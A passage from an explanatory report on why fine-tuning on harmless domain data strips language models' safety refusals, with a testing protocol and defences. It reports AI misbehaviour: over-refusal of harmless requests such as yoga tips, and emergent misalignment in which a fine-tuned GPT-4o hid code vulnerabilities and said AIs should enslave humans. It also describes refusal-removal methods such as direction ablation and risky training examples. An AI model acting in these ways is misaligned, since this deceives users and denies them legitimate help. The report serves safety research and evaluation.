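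Paramkusham got misleading results from a much simpler scorer. It searched the first 600 characters of each reply for 24 phrases such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry, but", and counted the reply as harmful compliance if it found none. It missed refusals from some models because they wrote "can't" and "I'm" with a curly apostrophe, which a program treats as a different character from the straight apostrophe used in the list.

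After legal training, Llama 3.2 1B therefore appeared to comply with 70.2% of harmful requests. The first version of Paramkusham's paper reported this as a severe loss of safety. When Paramkusham converted all the apostrophes to one form and rescored the same replies, the rate was 10.2%. The error had raised the original model's rate much less, from 8.5% to 13.0%. Correcting it reduced the apparent increase from legal training from 57 percentage points to under 2.

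Even with the apostrophes fixed, searching for a list of phrases can't distinguish harmful help from an irrelevant reply, since both lack a refusal. It also wrongly counts a reply as a refusal when the reply begins with an apology and then gives the dangerous instructions.

Two scorers can give different results without either being faulty, because they measure different things. SORRY-Bench's scorer measures whether a reply fulfils the request, while Llama Guard measures whether the reply is unsafe. A mild, harmless reply to a request for hate speech would count as compliance but not as harm. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that compliance was generally higher than harmfulness in models trained with Alpaca. For the smallest Llama, the two measures often moved in opposite directions during training.

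The choice of harmful requests can also reverse a conclusion. After training on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B was less harmful than the original model on SORRY-Bench's requests but more harmful on 500 requests that the team had selected from BeaverTails, another public collection. Both results came from the same scorer. Khan and colleagues found this kind of contradiction across their 100 models, so the claim that "fine-tuning made the model less safe" is incomplete unless it names the test.

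### Three harmful answers or six

Small tests have a further problem. Suppose a model gives 3 harmful answers to 100 requests before specialisation and 6 afterwards. The rate has doubled, but the standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary by chance from one sample of requests to another, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.03\times 0.97}{100}+\frac{0.06\times 0.94}{100}}\approx 0.029$$

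The observed difference of 0.03 is about one standard error, and researchers usually want about two before they rule out chance. At the same rates, the difference would reach two standard errors with about 380 requests per model. A team would need about 750 requests per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 3% to 6%.

This formula treats the two sets of requests as independent samples. Both models normally get the same requests, so it is better to count the requests on which the two behaved differently, much as Harmon and colleagues did for forgotten knowledge. If three requests went from refused to answered and none went the other way, the probability of a result this one-sided by chance is $2\times 0.5^3$, or 25%. With six changes in one direction and none in the other, it is about 3%.

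The increases that Qi and colleagues found are six to nine standard errors by the formula above, so they easily pass this kind of check. Gemma's rise from 1.5% to 2.2% after legal training does not, because it amounts to one or two extra answers in 200.

Sending more requests doesn't reduce the differences between seeds. When Paramkusham trained Llama 3.2 1B on healthcare data, the harmful compliance rates for the three seeds had a standard deviation of 4.0 points, so their average has a standard error of about 2.3. The increase of 4.8 points is only about twice the standard error, and three runs are too few to estimate the spread well. Paramkusham considers three seeds "marginal" for measuring harmful compliance.

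### A test protocol

A team that specialises a model can avoid most of these errors with a fairly modest set of tests:

1. Test the unmodified instruct model first, using the same system prompt, temperature and scorer as for the specialised model. Keep both sets of replies, so that it is possible to see which requests changed from refused to answered. If the original model already answers most of the harmful requests, find a test on which it has more refusals to lose.

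2. Choose the learning rate, LoRA settings and number of epochs by accuracy on domain questions held back from training. Only then measure safety. The same rule makes for fairer comparisons between ordinary LoRA and protective methods such as SafeLoRA, because each method gets settings that someone would actually use.

3. Train with several seeds, preferably five or more, and report the lowest and highest harmful-compliance rates as well as the average. This shows how reliable the training recipe is. The team will release only one of the resulting models, so that model needs the full set of tests itself, with repeated replies to each request if it will run above zero temperature.

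4. Check that the replies to harmful requests are coherent before trusting any safety score. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring perplexity, which shows how improbable a separate language model finds the text. For a reply of $T$ tokens it is

   $$\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t})\right)$$

If the separate model gives every token a probability of 0.05, the perplexity is 20. A sharp rise after training is a warning sign. A fluent reply can have low perplexity even if it has nothing to do with the request, so the team should also compare reply lengths and read a sample. For a model that will only give one-letter answers, the team can rewrite the harmful requests as multiple-choice questions.

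5. Use both general and domain-specific harmful requests, several hundred of each if possible, in every language that users will write in. General benchmarks are unlikely to include an order to display a patient's records on a television, and a hospital can't learn much about that risk from requests for malware. Score the replies with two different scorers and have a person read the ones on which they disagree.

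6. Include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Report refusals of these separately, as Seth, Sadhu and colleagues do in *SafeTune* (2026), a software library for measuring and repairing lost refusal, so that they don't raise the safety score. XSTest, a public benchmark, has 250 harmless requests of this kind alongside 200 unsafe ones for contrast. A team can also write its own, as Nakao and Takemoto did by having GPT-5.4 turn each harmful order to the robot into a similar but ethical one. When they added a standard safety reminder to the prompt, the smaller MedGemma model went from refusing 7.0% of these harmless orders to refusing 96.3%. A test with only harmful orders would have shown a modest improvement in a robot that had become useless.

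7. Run IFEval on the original and specialised models. If the score has fallen sharply, some replies that look like refusals may come from a model that can no longer carry out the request, and it might answer the same request if someone worded it differently.

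## Why can refusal disappear while knowledge survives?

Brief fine-tuning on harmless data can remove most of a model's refusals while leaving most of its knowledge in place. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of two instruct models on 100 examples from Alpaca. They did the same with versions they had first given extra safety training. The table shows harmful compliance on HEx-PHI, the collection used in the original Alpaca and Dolly experiments, and scores on MMLU, which measures general knowledge.

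| Model | Extra safety examples | Harmful compliance | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | none | 6.2% → 75.4% | 68.6 → 55.0 |
| | 256 | 0% → 85.7% | 66.5 → 52.5 |
| | 10,000 | 0% → 59.6% | 63.1 → 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | none | 7.3% → 63.6% | 74.3 → 69.7 |
| | 256 | 0% → 72.4% | 74.0 → 70.9 |
| | 10,000 | 0% → 67.5% | 73.7 → 68.7 |

The whole run took only 25 weight updates. Qwen lost three to five points on MMLU, which suggests that its knowledge survived. Llama lost 14 to 16, and after 5,000 examples it scored about 30%, little better than guessing. Fine-tuning can therefore damage knowledge too, but it removes refusal much sooner. The training method also matters a great deal, since the original Llama answered only 2.4% of harmful requests after LoRA training on 100 examples.

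Choosing examples that were unlikely to conflict with safety training reduced the damage to refusal but didn't prevent it, so a few bad examples can't fully explain the damage, and refusal itself seems to be fragile.

### Refusal may depend on the first few tokens

Chat models begin their refusals in very few ways. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to the harmful requests in HEx-PHI with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They argue that safety training mainly changes the probabilities of these opening tokens, and call the result shallow alignment.

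The probability of a harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$ is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest:

$$p(h\mid x)=p(h_1\mid x)\times p(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1)$$

If training pushes the first factor close to zero, the model will almost never give the harmful answer, even if the second factor hasn't changed. Ordinary safety training changes the second factor little. The example refusals people write start with the refusal, rather than breaking off partway through a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, a model that already opens with a refusal never writes the harmful continuation that would receive a low score.

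To see where safety training had acted, one study compared chat models with their base models token by token through harmful answers. The KL divergence between them was much larger over the first few tokens than later on. When the base models' replies already began with "I apologize, but I cannot", harmful compliance fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama-2-7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma-7B. Base models are trained on enough ordinary text to continue an apology in the usual way. The chat version of Llama 2, however, completed more than half of the harmful answers once they were well under way.

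This gives a simple reason why harmless data could do damage. Answers in a domain dataset start by answering, and training on them makes that kind of opening more probable for every request. Qi and colleagues tested the idea by limiting how far the first five tokens could move. Their loss multiplies each token's pull on the weights by

$$w_t = 2\,\sigma\!\left(\beta_t\log\frac{p_{\text{old}}(y_t)}{p_{\text{new}}(y_t)}\right)$$

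Here $\sigma$ is a function that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero, so every token starts with a weight of 1. The weight shrinks as the new model gives the training token more probability than the old model did, and a larger $\beta_t$ makes it shrink faster. Suppose training has tripled a token's probability. With $\beta_t=2$, which the team used for the second to fifth tokens, the weight is down to 0.20. With $\beta_t=0.1$, which it used after the fifth, the weight is still 0.95. (The first token had a milder limit, with $\beta_1=0.5$.)

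The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat, which answered 1.5% of harmful requests before training.

| Training data | Harmful compliance, ordinary loss | Harmful compliance, limited loss | Task score, ordinary loss | Task score, limited loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMSum, summaries of chats | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| SQL Create Context, database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
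| GSM8K, school mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

Limiting changes to the opening tokens preserved most refusals with little loss in task performance, except in mathematics, where ordinary training had removed few refusals. This is strong evidence for shallow alignment in Llama 2, because the team changed the suspected cause directly and used harmless data. The same experiment on Gemma-1.1-7B-IT was uninformative, since ordinary training never raised its rate of harmful responses above 2.9%.

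How deep a model's refusal goes depends on how its developer trained it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged form of preference tuning that suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly as the standard form, and still 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens. Newer models could therefore have deeper refusals than Llama 2 and the first Gemma models.

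### Refusal may depend on very few directions

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer outputs a few thousand numbers for it, called activations. One can treat these numbers as the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for the difference between the points that harmful and harmless requests produce. They took 128 requests of each kind, recorded the activations $x$ at one layer and one token position just after the request, and subtracted the averages:

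$$r = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{q\in D_{\text{harmful}}} x(q)\;-\;\frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{q\in D_{\text{harmless}}} x(q)$$

If activations had only two coordinates, and harmful requests averaged (3, 1) while harmless ones averaged (1, 1), $r$ would be (2, 0). The team computed a candidate $r$ for every layer and several token positions, then chose the one with the most effect on refusal in a separate set of requests as the model's refusal direction.

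In all 13 chat models tested, which had 1.8 to 72 billion weights, adding this direction to the activations made the model refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Suppressing the direction led models that had refused nearly all harmful requests to start answering them. Yet MMLU scores barely fell, from 79.9 to 79.8 for Llama-3 70B and from 77.2 to 76.5 for Qwen 72B. This is the most direct evidence in the debate that a model can stop refusing without losing its knowledge.

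Describing refusal as a single direction is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that were too vague or beyond the model's abilities. The directions differed, and removing one left other refusal components in place. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, cites work by Wollschläger and colleagues that found families of directions that can control refusal. Even so, refusal seems to depend on a small part of the activations.

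That makes refusal easy to lose but doesn't explain why training on contracts or case notes would affect that small part. A random change would be spread over thousands of directions and mostly miss it. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what their direction represents. It might be "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. *Minionese* reports that Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated the two, finding a harmfulness signal at the end of the request and a refusal signal just after it, and that the harmfulness signal could persist when refusal had failed.

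### Refusal may give way to pretraining

Developers use far more data to pretrain a model, such as Olmo 3, than to teach it to refuse. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that this imbalance pulls a model back towards its pretraining whenever anyone trains it further, a tendency the paper calls elasticity.

Their argument treats a language model as a way of compressing data, since text that a model predicts well takes fewer bits to store. They derive that when new data disturb the model, the fit to each older dataset worsens in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further:

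$$F \propto |D_i|\cdot\Delta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

$|D_i|$ is the size of an older dataset and $\Delta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is how much further the model has moved from it. If the pretraining set is a thousand times larger than the safety set, the fit to the safety data worsens a thousand times as much. The theorem assumes an idealised model that compresses all the datasets together, so it does not account for the order of training, on which real fine-tuning depends heavily.

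The experiments are more persuasive than the theorem, but they don't quite test specialisation. In one, the team saved versions of a model at successive points in SFT and trained each on another's answers. Training a later version on an earlier one's answers gave a lower training loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, sometimes by a tiny margin. In another, they trained Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safe training started out safer, deteriorated faster and ended up less safe. This rebound was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining. However, a specialised dataset, such as one of contract questions, doesn't directly oppose refusal the way unsafe answers do.

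Results from training on harmless data fit elasticity less well. Guo and colleagues found that after fine-tuning on Alpaca or Dolly, models given 10,000 extra safety examples complied with fewer harmful requests than models given 256. The spring formula predicts this, because the effects of a larger safety set should persist better, but Ji and colleagues' rebound experiments suggest the opposite.

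Specialised models often imitate their fine-tuning data. For instance, Qwen models trained on multiple-choice science answered harmful requests with single letters, and coder models put ordinary answers inside code. This is a bigger difficulty for the view that elasticity is the main cause, because elasticity should make models drift back towards the general text of pretraining.

### Refusal may have lost its link to the output

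Guo and colleagues propose that a model learns to recognize harmful content in pretraining, and that safety training then connects this recognition to refusal. Recognition here means only that harmful requests produce distinctive activations. In their account, harmless fine-tuning breaks the connection, which they call output routing, but leaves the recognition largely intact.

Their first evidence concerns sharpness, or how sensitive a behaviour is to small changes in the weights. Take a harmful request and the refusal that should follow it. Now nudge the weights of one part of the model slightly, in whichever direction does the most harm. If the probability of the refusal hardly moves, the model is flat there, and if it changes a lot, the model is sharp. To estimate this, the team computed the gradient $g_i$ for each example, which shows how the log-probability of the right reply responds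 to each weight, and averaged the products:

$$\hat F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i g_i^{\top}$$

This is the empirical Fisher matrix, and its largest eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the sharpness. A nudge of size $\alpha$ in the worst direction shifts the model's output by a KL divergence of roughly $\tfrac12\lambda\alpha^2$. If $\lambda$ rises 11.2-fold, a nudge less than a third as large produces the same shift.

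The team compared sharpness for refusals with sharpness for answers to SciQ, a set of science questions. In the original Llama, one direction accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity for refusals and 27% for science answers. Extra safety training then made refusals about a hundred times less sharp across most layers. After training on the 100 Alpaca examples, sharpness for refusals kept falling in the middle layers but rose 11.2-fold in one module of the last layer, where sharpness for science answers rose only 1.2-fold. Guo and colleagues conclude that the route from recognition to refusal had become fragile near the output, while the route to science answers had barely changed.

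The rise in sharpness could also be a symptom of lost refusals. Gradients are small when a model already gives the right reply a high probability, and they grow as that probability falls. In the simplest case, a choice between refusing and complying, the estimate is proportional to $(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the probability of refusing, so it grows a hundredfold when $p$ falls from 0.99 to 0.90. A model that is losing its refusals will therefore look sharper whatever the reason for the loss. This wouldn't by itself explain why only the last layers became sharper, so the location of the increase is more informative than its size. Measuring sharpness after every few updates would show whether it rises before refusals begin to fail.

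The team then used the logit lens, which converts each layer's activations into token probabilities, as if that layer were the last. In the safe model, refusal words gained strength through the late layers and overtook words that begin a compliant answer. After the Alpaca run, the model still had a refusal signal that gained strength, but the compliant words rose earlier and higher.

The team used activation patching to test for cause. They ran the same harmful request through the safe model and the model produced by fine-tuning it on Alpaca, then copied activations from one into the other, one layer at a time, at the position where the model chooses its first token. Copying the safe model's last-layer activations into the fine-tuned model restored 96.9% of the original lead of refusal words over compliant ones. Copying in the opposite direction removed that lead from the safe model.

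The 96.9% is much weaker evidence for a late cause than it sounds. After the last layer, a model only rescales the activations and turns them into token probabilities, so copying the final activations almost by definition copies the choice of first token. A fault that arose in the fifth layer would give nearly the same figure. Patches at earlier layers had smaller effects, which favours a late cause, but each patch covered only one token position, so later layers could still draw on unpatched activations from the request.

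Finally, Guo and colleagues showed that refusal is easy to restore. Training on ten safety examples returned harmful compliance to 0% after the 100-example fine-tuning run, and 50 were enough after the run of 5,000. Even without further training, starting the reply with an apology cut the rate from 85.7% to 34.9% in one Llama model and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another. They take this as a sign that the relevant representations had survived.

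Qi and colleagues' results with base models weaken the point about apologies, because an apology made those models refuse too, even though they had never had any safety training. Recovery from ten examples is better evidence, but it needs a comparison with a base model given the same ten. Models can also easily learn to refuse too often. Guo and colleagues checked the repaired models on MMLU and two other question-answering tests, none of which would show whether a model had begun to refuse harmless requests.

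Some evidence also suggests that fine-tuning can weaken a model's recognition of harmful requests. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, compared Llama-2-7B-Chat with a version fine-tuned on medical data. At layer 13 of 32, the activations for harmful and harmless requests had moved closer together. The layer also contributed about a quarter less along the refusal direction, almost entirely because the signal from earlier layers was already weaker, rather than because the layer's own weights had changed. The weakening thus occurred well before the last layer and affected recognition itself, although the medical model still refused all 100 plainly harmful requests in a standard test.

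### Knowledge can also be hidden

Something similar happens to facts. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a small model from scratch on the biographies of 100,000 invented people, then taught it to answer questions about them. Next they trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 updates, its accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

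To find out whether the model had lost the facts, Zheng and colleagues retrained it on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% when they did this within the first 150 updates of the second task, and to 96% when they did it at the end. The retraining contained no facts about the people in the test, so the model must have kept those facts. The researchers call this spurious forgetting, in which the model loses the ability to apply what it knows to the task.

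They found the same pattern in refusal. After training on ten examples designed to weaken its refusals, Llama-2-7B-Chat went from refusing every harmful test request to refusing none, and training on ten examples of refusals restored its refusal rate to about 99%. The inference is weaker here than it was for the biographies, because training on ten refusals can teach a model to refuse in general, while training on one person's birthday can't teach it another's.

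Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, worked out how new training could hide old facts. They split the change in a model's scores for possible answers into two parts:

$$z_a(t)-z_a(0)=c(t)+v_a(t)$$

The term $c(t)$ is the average change for all old facts of the same type, and $v_a(t)$ is the remaining change for fact $a$. When all the new answers come from one part of the vocabulary, training first shifts all predictions towards that part and away from old answers elsewhere in the vocabulary. In a small model trained on invented biographies, subtracting $c(t)$ restored almost perfect recall. The individual changes $v_a(t)$ built up more slowly and did lasting damage.

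The shared shift sometimes reverses by itself. Palit and colleagues trained OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, on invented people with randomly assigned employers and home towns. Its recall of older facts collapsed, then recovered as it learned the new ones, even though the old facts were not in the fine-tuning data. When the new facts concerned real products and their makers, recall kept declining. A product's type helps predict its maker, so the shared shift stayed useful and training never undid it. Removing one direction from the update to each weight matrix restored recall of most of the old facts, which shows that they had been hidden.

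If refusals behave like old facts, a shared shift towards answering could reverse with one dataset and persist with another. This could explain why harmful compliance fell with longer training in the experiments by Vishnubhotla and colleagues but not in those by Fraser and colleagues. It's a guess, since Palit and colleagues studied only facts.

### Which predictions separate the explanations

Shallow alignment and output routing can both be right, since the first describes the model's output and the second describes what happens inside the model. They are also closely related. Guo and colleagues took both their logit-lens and patching measurements at the first token of the reply, which is where Qi and colleagues locate most of safety training's effect. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) makes a similar link for other tasks,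 arguing that spurious forgetting is only a few tokens deep.

They do differ from the account that the model no longer detects harm. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that the internal signal of harm in safety-trained models grows clearer as a harmful answer gets longer, although it appears mainly at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. A model can evidently detect harm and keep writing. The medical Llama shows that specialisation can also weaken the signal. Tracking harm detection and refusal together in one model during harmless training would settle which fails first.

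The explanations also differ on which layers are responsible, with Guo and colleagues pointing to the last layers and Zheng and colleagues to the first. When Zheng and colleagues repeated their ten-example experiment with the first six layers frozen, harmful compliance was 1.2% instead of 99.8%. Refusal survived even though the last layers were free to change. That counts against the fault lying only in the last layers, although the ten examples were designed to do harm and the model was an older one. Changes in the first layers might have their largest effects near the output, which would reconcile the two findings. Freezing the first layers in one fine-tuning run and the last layers in another, both on ordinary domain data, would test this with little compute.

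### Do they explain lost instruction-following?

Arditi and colleagues could suppress the refusal direction without any obvious change in how models chatted, so a model can lose its refusals and still follow instructions. Instruction-following must therefore fail for some other reason, or through a more general change that affects both.

Shallow alignment explains part of the loss of instruction-following. If a prompt asks for a single letter and the model opens with an explanation, it breaks the instruction at the first token. But a minimum of 300 words or a ban on commas applies to the whole reply, so a correct opening doesn't ensure compliance. Under elasticity, instruction-following and refusal should both be fragile, since Olmo 3's SFT mix had roughly as many prompts for precise instructions as for safety. The difficulty for elasticity is again that the failures tend to resemble the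 new training data.

Lost access is the most promising explanation. Zheng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on eight tasks in turn, including coding, mathematics and questions about specialist subjects. Accuracy on an earlier task sometimes fell to zero, then rose again while the model trained on a different one. The later task is unlikely to have re-taught the earlier one, so the model had probably stopped answering in the right way. Thinking Machines' recovery stage also fits this explanation, because it quickly restored most of the IFEval score that Qwen3-8B had lost. But quick recovery is only indirect evidence, and this recovery was incomplete. Repeating Guo and colleagues' measurements with prompts that ask for a particular format would help test the explanation, by comparing the layers at which a model registers the instruction with those at which it stops following it.

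## Which training examples cause the loss, and which prevent it?

The choice of harmless training examples can matter more than their number. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on several sets of 100 examples from Alpaca and then sent it 520 harmful requests, none of which it had answered before this training. They also ranked Alpaca's examples by their likely effect on refusal and trained on the top 100. The table gives averages over five runs.

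| Training data | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0% |
| 100 requests for lists | 39.4% |
| 100 mathematics questions | 56.3% |
| 100 random examples, with the answers rewritten as lists | 55.5% |
| The 100 examples ranked riskiest | 71.0% |
| All of Alpaca | 34.6% |

The riskiest harmless examples did slightly more damage than 100 openly harmful ones, which produced a rate of 65.8%. Many of these harmless examples were lists, bullet points or mathematics.

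The rewritten answers are the most informative evidence, because the questions stayed the same and only the format of the answers changed. He et al. suggest that training on lists makes a reply more likely to open with a number instead of an apology, which fits the theory of shallow alignment.

Very short answers can also weaken refusal. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for examples that were unusual for the model (outliers) in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*. Over 90% of the strongest outliers had extremely short answers. Refusal seems to depend on the opening tokens of a reply, and a three-token answer has no others, so training on it changes that part directly. Models trained only on such answers also replied to harmful requests in a word or two, which limited the help they gave. But when the researchers corrected for length, they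 found other harmless examples that weakened refusal and left the model able to write in detail.

Much domain data consists of short labels, such as diagnosis codes or yes-or-no decisions on insurance claims. Screening for offensive content would miss most of the risky examples, since standard moderation tools flagged few of them. A company may also start with a model that an earlier developer's fine-tuning has already damaged. When Guan and colleagues trained a model on outliers and then on 2,000 clinical questions, much of the harmfulness remained.

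A dataset's format alone poorly predicts how much damage it will do. He and colleagues found that training on 100 random questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, raised harmful compliance to 41%, but Qi and colleagues saw a rise of less than two percentage points when they trained the same model on GSM8K. Guo and colleagues found that random subsets of harmless data could do about as much damage as selected ones.

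Removing the risky examples might still help. Training on the 100 GSM8K questions ranked least risky produced a harmful-compliance rate of 19.4%, less than half the rate for random questions. Mathematics accuracy was similar (19.2%, against 21.0% for random questions), but the original model had already scored 18.4%. These scores have a standard error of almost two points on a 500-question test, so the model did not clearly learn any mathematics from either set. The safer examples may also have changed the model least.

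### Questions the model used to refuse

A hospital's training data may include questions about lethal doses, and a security company's may include requests to explain how a piece of malware works. General instruct models sometimes refuse these requests even when the person has a good reason to ask, and a team may specialise a model partly to prevent such refusals. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, found that teaching a model to answer harmless questions it used to refuse can also make it answer harmful ones.

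Medical and security data may therefore carry more risk than their content suggests, especially if the original model refused too much. Before training, a team can run the original model on the fine-tuning questions and count the refusals. If the model refuses many of them, the tests after training should include plenty of harmful requests from the same field.

### When the data themselves are faulty

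A different problem arises when the training answers are harmful, as with bad medical advice or insecure code. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks. In each task, a user asked for help and the answer contained a security vulnerability without mentioning it. The tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks.

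The fine-tuned GPT-4o also misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code. On a set of selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning malicious, deceptive or otherwise contrary to its developers' intentions. Some praised Nazi ideology or asserted that AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. For the newer GPT-4.1, the rate rose to about 50% after the same kind of training. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

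Training on the same insecure code produced no similar misbehaviour when the user in the examples explicitly asked for vulnerable code, for instance to teach a class. Neither did training on secure code. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the apparent intent behind the answers matters, since a helpful assistant could write flawed code on request but only a malicious one would hide the flaws from the user.

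Emergent misalignment is separate from the loss of refusal. Models trained on insecure code mostly kept refusing openly harmful requests, while models trained to comply with such requests did not show the same broad misbehaviour. A company that tests only whether a model complies with harmful requests could therefore miss emergent misalignment.

A better test would ask ordinary open-ended questions, some of them in the format of the training data. Asking for answers as Python code raised the misalignment rate in every insecure-code model, including some that had looked normal on the plain questions. The test should also include many questions, because Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the misbehaviour affects some questions much more than others.

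Emergent misalignment can also come from data in the fields where companies specialise models. Betley and colleagues cite experiments in which training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports recommendations produced misalignment rates of up to 40%. But most of this training data was at least partly synthetic. One group that used incorrect answers written by people also found broad misalignment, but the misalignment was closely tied to incoherent replies. It is therefore hard to predict the effect of training on a real company's code, in which most files are sound and some have accidental flaws.

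Changes to the training run seem unlikely to solve the problem. When Betley and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on insecure code, misaligned answers kept becoming more probable as the model got better at the task, so stopping early would not have cleanly separated learning the task from becoming misaligned. Zhang and colleagues tried different learning schedules and found no strong run with better behaviour at a similar training loss. Correcting or removing the faulty answers in the training data is probably more promising.

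### Adding refusals to the domain data

The simplest way to preserve refusal is to include some refusals in the training data. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) trained three base models, including Meta's LLaMA 7B, on 20,000 general instructions from Alpaca and 100 to 2,000 safety examples, most of which paired a harmful instruction with a refusal. The models' responses became less harmful with 100 safety examples, and substantially less harmful with 500 to 1,000. The rule of thumb that about 3% safety data is enough comes from this result.

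Adding safety examples had almost no effect on general ability. LLaMA 7B scored 77.2% on BoolQ, a reading comprehension test, without safety examples and 77.1% with 2,000. But with 2,000, about 9% of the training data, the model responded to more than half of 50 harmless questions as if they were dangerous. The questions, such as how to kill weeds, only resembled harmful ones.

LLaMA 7B had never learned to refuse, so the 3% figure measures how much data it takes to teach a base model to refuse. An instruct model may need less data to keep refusing. Guan and colleagues found that adding as few as five safety examples to the outliers reduced the harmfulness of Llama-2-7B-Chat.

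The wording of safety examples also affects how often a model refuses. Bianchi and colleagues trained some models to refuse harmful questions, such as how to break into a house, and others to refuse the same requests phrased as instructions, such as to write a guide to breaking in. The models trained on questions complied with harmful instructions more often than those trained on instructions. A company should therefore phrase its safety examples in the ways its users might phrase a request.

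### Replay with examples the model writes

The obvious material for replay is the data that taught the model to refuse in the first place. Few developers release it. Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, had each instruct model write a substitute:

1. The model generates requests on safety topics and then answers them.
2. Filters remove requests that are repetitive, garbled or off topic.
3. A separate safety classifier finds the harmful answers, and the team replaces them with safe ones.
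4. The finished examples make up 10% of the fine-tuning data.

They tested this on four older instruct models and five tasks, including medical exam questions from MedQA, and compared it with two public safety datasets, AEGIS and BeaverTails. The table shows the percentage of replies that a safety classifier marked as harmful, averaged over the five tasks.

| Model | Task data only | With AEGIS | With BeaverTails | With self-written examples |
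|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.95 | 2.53 | 14.01 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.28 | 3.62 | 31.60 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16.41 | 11.78 | 42.21 | 10.70 |
| Mistral 7B | 45.54 | 12.81 | 43.42 | 13.68 |

Self-written examples helped every model, while BeaverTails made three of the four much more harmful. Guan and colleagues had also found that adding more BeaverTails examples could slightly raise harmfulness, and they noted that many of its safe answers are neutral replies rather than refusals. Paramkusham found that replay raised harmful compliance, so training on a dataset labeled as safety data doesn't always protect a model.

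OLMo 2 is the only one of the four models whose original safety data are public. Replaying those data gave OLMo 2 a rate of 0.60%, about the same as the 0.50% from self-written examples.

For Llama 3, most of the benefit came from correcting the bad answers. Replaying the model's self-written examples unfiltered left harmfulness at 5.91%, hardly better than no replay. Filtering the requests and leaving out the harmful answers gave 4.99%, and replacing those answers with safe ones gave 0.58%. The tuned model ended up less harmful than the original, so Fang and colleagues had improved Llama 3's refusals as well as preserved them. OLMo 2 rarely gave harmful answers to begin with, and its uncorrected examples worked almost as well as the corrected ones.

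Replay usually lowered task accuracy only slightly, if at all. Llama 3 scored 61.1% on MedQA without replay and 61.3% with it. Mistral, however, lost about four points on MedQA and nine on WinoGrande, a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns. The team mainly measured task accuracy and harmfulness, neither of which would reveal over-refusal. This is a significant gap, because Bianchi and colleagues found over-refusal when safety examples made up 9% of the data.

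A larger share of replay sometimes made the model less safe. Increasing safety examples from 10% to 30% of the GSM8K training mix raised Llama 3's rate of harmful answers on WildJailbreak, one of the four safety tests, from 0.86% to 8.07%. Fang and colleagues suggest that the additional data introduced noise. Or the corrected answers may have run out. The team wanted them to make up half of the safety examples, but fewer than one in ten generated answers was harmful and needed correction. The larger safety share may therefore have contained mostly answers that Llama 3 already gave, and those had done little to protect it.

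### Small doses of pretraining text

A team can preserve general knowledge by replaying ordinary text instead of refusals. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 41 million to 1.3 billion weights, then fine-tuned them on text from 12 domains, including court opinions and medical papers, mixed with up to 5% of the original pretraining text. They measured forgetting as the rise in the model's loss on pretraining text.

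Across 1,500 runs, they could predict that loss closely with the formula

$$L = L_0 + A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\big((1+Bp)N\big)^{\alpha}} + E$$

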